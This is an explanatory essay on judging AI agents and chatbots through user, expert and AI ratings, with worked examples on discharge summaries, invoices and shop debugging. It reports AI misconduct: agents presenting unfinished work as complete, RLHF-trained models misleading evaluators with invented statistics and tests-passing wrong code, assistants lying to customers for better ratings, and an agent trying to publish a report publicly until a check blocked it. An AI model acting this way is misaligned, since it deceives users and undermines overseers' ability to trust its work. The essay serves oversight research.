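Users provide the material for this index, including the requests and permissions that determine whether an action was authorized, but they appear to do little of the judging. Arena's definitions do not require the user to have noticed the failure. The help page does not specify who or what applies those definitions. People would need 15,000 hours to read 90,000 sessions at ten minutes each, so software probably did most of the labeling.

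Users' reactions count directly in a different ranking, the Agent Arena Index. Arena assigns each session a model at random and averages four signals with equal weight. Three of them come from users:

- whether the user's final click on a task approves or disapproves of the result
- whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages
- whether the user accepts the agent's next attempt after correcting it

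The fourth is how quickly the agent recovers from its own faulty shell commands, which the software can record without the user.

Arena has observed agents leaving part of a job undone and presenting the result as complete. A user who believes such a claim may click approve, much as Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked an agent that had failed them. Measuring deceptive completion therefore requires comparing the agent's claim with the work it did.

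In other cases, the danger comes from the user. On December 3, 2026, Arena published a preview of a safety ranking based on 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, selected from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models without internet access and had other models grade the results. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that the agents complied in about 15% of the runs, ranging from 3.6% for the safest model to 44.2% for the least safe. An approval prompt doesn't protect against this, because someone who has asked for help with a fraud will approve the commands that carry it out. Reading only the agent's reply can also be misleading, because in 29.5% of cases the model refused after it had already taken an action.

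### Which decisions deserve a user's attention

A programmer who spends ten minutes a day on approvals has six seconds per prompt if there are a hundred prompts, but two minutes if there are five. Asking about fewer safe commands also makes dangerous ones more common among the remaining prompts. If software correctly handled 95 of every 100 prompts, all of them safe, the assumed base rate of dangerous commands would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, and the research on rare targets suggests that people would then miss fewer of them.

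The remaining prompts should be about actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo. Emptying a temporary folder does not qualify, nor does an edit that the programmer can reverse with one command.

Questions to users should also concern something the user knows and the software does not. The 1,053 testers had no projects of their own, so the study could not measure how well people answer such questions. In one incident at Anthropic, after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Unlike a stranger reading the command, the user could say whether the report was allowed to leave the company.

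Users seem to care about deciding where the work should go. On Arena, people usually begin by handing over a whole job, but after seeing the agent's first response, they take back control far more often than they give up more of it. Prompts to approve single commands rarely let them make that decision.

A prompt about intent should describe the command's consequence in ordinary words. Software other than the agent should check the description against the command, because an agent that has misunderstood the job may also describe it wrongly. During the sales-tax repair, the prompt could read, "The next step will recalculate the tax on 1,240 invoices that customers have already paid. Do you want that?" If the programmer replies, "No, only the unpaid ones", the answer stops the command and corrects the agent, and the developer gets both the refusal and the reason for it.

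## Judging work that users cannot check

The programmer could say which invoices to recalculate because that was their own decision, but they may not know whether the agent applied the right tax rate to each one.

### A million ratings of an invisible mistake

Suppose a chatbot summarizes a hospital discharge letter for a patient who has just started a blood thinner. Page six of the letter includes an instruction to stop taking ibuprofen, because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The summary is clear and friendly but leaves this instruction out. The patient reads only the summary and presses thumbs-up.

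Each rating multiplies the odds that the summary is faulty by

P(this rating if the summary is faulty) / P(this rating if it is sound)

Patients who cannot see the omission give faulty and sound summaries the same ratings, so even a million of their ratings would not change the odds that a summary is faulty. If a pharmacist notices 90% of such omissions and wrongly objects to 5% of sound summaries, a single objection multiplies those odds by 18 (90% divided by 5%).

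A large crowd of raters can also make the developer confident in the wrong choice. Suppose summaries without warnings are slightly more pleasant to read, and 81% of their ratings are thumbs-up, against 80% for complete summaries. With 100 ratings of each, the developer could not detect the difference. With a million of each, the gap would be almost 18 times its standard error, and the developer would correctly conclude that patients prefer the summaries without warnings, even though leaving out the warnings is dangerous.

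### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of training a model on approval from people who can miss mistakes. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

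The rewards imitated human judgment. For the questions, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and another from Chatbot Arena votes. The team had noticed that people evaluating the programs usually wrote two or three simple tests, so it rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set.

The team then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They all earned more money for correct judgments, and none of them knew whether they were judging output from the original model or the trained one.

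| | Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The answers themselves hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change in correctness for the model trained on Arena votes as −1.8 points.

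An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If the evaluators' mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right 37% of the time with three evaluators and only 4% of the time with 101.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student wrote, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of them. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so the students depended more on their tests. On the reading questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and arguments that were now internally consistent. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less.

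These were small models, and the evaluators had only minutes. Someone with their own money at stake may check more carefully, though many chatbot users spend less than three minutes checking.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found similar effects in the wording of models' answers. Training of this kind raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading someone with true statements. Paltering is an especially difficult problem for user feedback, because a user who checks every sentence will find nothing false.

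*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the argument to research written by AI. If training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss, and the volume of work will push reviewers to hurry. This is a prediction, but the students' tests are a small example.

### Asking only what the user knows

The patient can't judge whether two drugs are safe together, but they may know something that is in neither the letter nor the summary, such as that they buy ibuprofen at the supermarket for a bad knee. They would need a pharmacist to answer "Is this summary safe?", but they can answer "Do you take any painkillers that you buy without a prescription?" in five seconds. A pharmacist or a database of drug interactions can then use that answer to check whether the drugs are safe together.

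Users can also say what they meant, as the programmer did about the invoices, and whether a result worked when they tried it. Their verdict on the result covers only the cases they tried. Customers try a program on more varied cases than Wen and colleagues' students did, but most of those cases are still ordinary. The developer should therefore record what the user tested along with the verdict. For example, "It worked on last month's 40 invoices" is a more useful label than "it works" because it specifies what was tested.

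Users may also prefer specific questions to general warnings. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults, 70% of whom said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Participants disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to guidance on checking results and giving feedback.

### Asking after the result is visible

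In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, training on later ratings led to better decisions, because an immediate rating reflects only what the customer expects to happen.

Take a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable set at the lowest price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1 and buying nothing is worth 0. If *b* is the customer's belief that the set has 8K, the purchase seems to be worth

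*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1

If a false claim raises *b* to 95%, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.9. An honest assistant admits that no set in the shop has 8K, so the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. The lie therefore gets the better rating that day, even though the purchase turns out to be worth −1 when the television arrives, less than the 0 from the honest answer.

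The benefit of later ratings extended beyond shopping conversations, the only kind used to train the two versions. On a standard set of tests for invented facts, where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43, and the version trained on later ratings averaged 0.50.

Immediate ratings seem to carry information about how well people decide until a model trains on them. Among people who used the assistant trained on later ratings, those who were happier right after the chat also tended to make better decisions. The researchers found no significant relationship among people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings.

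Later ratings also miss some mistakes. Customers who bought nothing got no new information, so their ratings would not correct an assistant that had talked them out of buying a good television. In the simulated training, partial information about the outcome reduced the gap between satisfaction and real value, and full information aligned the two. Real customers mostly get partial information, because they find out about the product they bought but not about the cheaper one they passed over.

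Waiting to ask users how things turned out is a poor way to judge the summary of the discharge letter. Suppose one in 50 patients who combine the two drugs has a serious bleed within a month. Out of 1,000 such patients, 980 would report that all was well, and the other 20 might never connect the bleeding with a summary they read weeks earlier. Researchers also shouldn't collect labels by waiting for patients to bleed. Delayed questions are better suited to mistakes that users reliably discover before much damage is done, such as a hotel booking for the wrong date that can still be changed.

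### Splitting the work, or pointing to the doubtful part

A developer could split the summary into pieces small enough for the patient to check. If the patient takes twelve medicines, the software could show one line at a time and ask whether the name and dose match the box. This would catch a wrong dose but not the ibuprofen problem, because "ibuprofen, 400 mg" and the line about the blood thinner can both match their boxes even though the two drugs are dangerous together. Checking for combinations like this would mean considering 66 pairs of medicines. Similarly, two software functions can each work alone but fail together.

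Another approach is to have an AI system read the whole work and point people to the doubtful passages. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best one found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so combining different reviewers can catch many errors that a single reviewer misses. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matters because a tool that flagged every sentence would find every planted error.

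All seven errors that every system missed were omissions that Litvak had created by deleting something from a paper. The missing ibuprofen warning is also an omission. An AI reviewer that has the letter can compare it with the summary, which is easier than noticing a gap in a paper with nothing to compare it to. If the reviewer sees only the summary, it can't point to the passage that was left out.

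Pointing people to specific sentences also shapes what they look at. If the software highlights two sentences of a summary and the patient approves both, the record may seem to show that the patient checked the whole summary when they read only those two. Wen and colleagues noted that most research on splitting tasks, AI critiques and AI debates had not tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors.

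*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts notice when the AI helping them is wrong. Experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught more of the errors where the AI had reported something that wasn't there (51%) than of those where it had missed something (40%).

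At those rates, an expert's approval is weak evidence. If the AI judge is wrong 10% of the time, an expert's objection raises the probability of an error to 33%, while approval lowers it only to 6.5%.

However, the AI's mistakes rarely misled the experts. Where the AI was wrong, they changed 21% of their 312 ratings, and only 17% of those changes, or about 11 ratings, went in the wrong direction. They also changed few ratings where the AI was right, so they mostly kept their first opinion either way. A patient who has no first opinion about drug interactions might be much easier to sway.

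A developer can measure this by collecting the user's answer before showing the AI's opinion, and by sometimes highlighting a passage that experts have already found to be sound. If users normally object to 5% of sound passages but object to 20% of highlighted ones, the highlighting is itself causing objections.

### Learning from a specialist who can only rule things out

Suppose an online shop has five engineering teams, each responsible for one component. When the site breaks, an AI agent names the component at fault. No engineer understands the whole system well enough to check the agent, but each team can tell whether the fault is in its own component. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to measure an agent's accuracy from this kind of partial answer, and mentions debugging as a possible use.

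For each breakdown, the software asks one randomly chosen team whether the fault is in its component. A yes identifies the faulty component, while a no is a complementary label, which only rules one component out. After 1,000 breakdowns, the shop can expect about 200 yeses and 800 noes.

We now consider only the noes. Let *K* be the number of options, *A* the agent's accuracy, and *q* the share of cases in which the agent chose the option that the team ruled out.

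- If the agent is right, it cannot have chosen the ruled-out option, assuming the team is reliable.
- If the agent is wrong, it chose one of the *K* − 1 wrong options. The software picked the ruled-out option at random from the same *K* − 1, so the two coincide with probability 1/(*K* − 1).

The agent is wrong with probability 1 − *A*, which gives

*q* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1), and so *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

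Suppose the agent had blamed the ruled-out component in 48 of the 800 cases, or 6%. Its accuracy would then be 1 − 4 × 0.06 = 76%. The paper instead defines *q* as the share of cases in which the model avoids the ruled-out option, and writes the formula as (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2). With *q* = 0.94, this gives the same result, 4 × 0.94 − 3 = 76%.

A no carries less information than a full answer, so the developer needs more of them. To match the precision of one full answer takes

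1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*

noes, or about 4.9 here. The 800 noes give a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 800 full answers. Adding the 200 yeses, with each group weighted by its precision, reduces the margin to about 4.4 points.

The formula works only if the ruled-out option is chosen at random. In ordinary feedback it isn't, because users reject the answer the AI gave them. The ruled-out option would then always be the AI's choice, so *q* would be 100% and the formula would give an accuracy of −300%. Asking people to rule out the most tempting wrong answer also makes the estimate too low, because the AI is more likely to have chosen that answer than a random wrong one.

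The "no" answers must also be reliable. If 2% of them came from teams that were at fault, the estimate would drop from 76% to about 70%. A team that expects blame for answering "yes" has a reason to answer "no", so a shop using this method shouldn't punish teams for their answers.

Finally, each problem needs a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer. This rules out a breakdown with two causes or an open-ended question such as how to redesign the checkout page.

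The paper's experiments generated the "no" labels from known answers instead of collecting them from specialists, so they test the arithmetic more than the specialists' judgment. On questions from a medical licensing exam, accuracy estimates from 300 "no" labels averaged 92.7%, almost exactly the accuracy on the full set. On a small set of Japanese company reports sorted into 16 industries, the method estimated accuracy at 11%, compared with 19% from ordinary labels, and the standard deviation for a single run was about 16 points. The estimates are noisier when there are more answer options or when accuracy is lower.

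The researchers also used such labels to guide an automatic search for better AI agents. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three tests, although the team tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better.

In the shop, each of the 48 matches is a breakdown that the agent certainly misdiagnosed. An accuracy of 76% implies about 192 wrong answers among the 800, so the other 144 remain unidentified. Engineers can use the method to learn whether one agent is better than another, but not to decide whether to trust a new diagnosis.

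### Experts and AI judges

If users cannot check the work, a developer can pay experts to judge it, but this can work poorly when nobody can look up the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by an AI model. When the researchers scored alone, their preferences between two proposals matched other researchers' 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

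The team then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Some disagreements had come from different views on whether a method would work, and others from misreading the proposal. Among judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. The team kept only pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores and limited how often one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. A stricter comparison, possible for only 50 of these pairs, gave 83%.

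Baig and colleagues then asked AI models to predict the researchers' choices. The models available in August 2026 got between about 41% and 60% right, give or take roughly 10 points. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It did much worse when both answered the same question, partly because it overweighted how well each proposal answered that question.

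The 77% measures agreement among the researchers, who could agree and still be wrong. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed each researcher about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. This still added up to about 90 hours of expert time, or nearly an hour for each pair the team kept. If trained researchers need a discussion to agree much better than chance, the public will not provide the same judgment through a rating button.

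AI does much better when software can measure the result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems, each with a numerical score, and compared how well they chose experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37 times the human's. However, a developer who has such a score has little need for anyone's opinion of the work.

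Expert panels are also hard to repeat. For *EuroExec* (2026), experts graded AI answers to open-ended questions about business decisions, but they had written an ideal answer for only 33 of the 413 questions. The researchers expected that different experts would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models would be impractical once the original experts were unavailable. An AI judge can grade a new model the same day, but it will have the same biases as before.

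AI judges were better than 1,053 testers at spotting dangerous commands, but they often overlooked the value of users' corrections. They seem to be better at catching faults that are visible in the work than faults that depend on what the user wanted or knew.

### Which judgments to ask users for

The discharge letter needs all three kinds of judge.

| Question | Who should answer it | Why |
|---|---|---|
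| Does the summary contain every instruction in the letter? | An AI judge, with experts checking a sample | Both documents are available to compare |
| Is ibuprofen safe with this blood thinner? | A pharmacist or a drug database | The patient cannot tell by looking |
| Which medicines does the patient take at home? | The patient | The hospital's record may be incomplete |
| Did the patient want a short list or a full explanation? | The patient | It depends on what they want |
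| Does the patient know what to do tomorrow morning? | The patient, through a question about it | Feeling well informed is not the same as being so |

No expert or AI judge can supply the patient's answers unless the patient has already given the information somewhere. Answering takes the patient seconds and requires no medical knowledge.

Developers should not ask users whether a diagnosis is correct, whether code is secure or whether a research plan is sound, unless the user is qualified and has time to check. Otherwise the answer would add little information, and developers would be recording human approval of something that no competent person had examined.

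The last question in the table can expose a mistake that the patient has not noticed. After the patient has read the summary, the chatbot could ask, "What will you take if your knee hurts tomorrow?" A patient who would have given the summary a thumbs-up may answer "ibuprofen". Anyone who has the letter can then see that the summary left out the warning, and the chatbot can correct the patient before they take the tablet.
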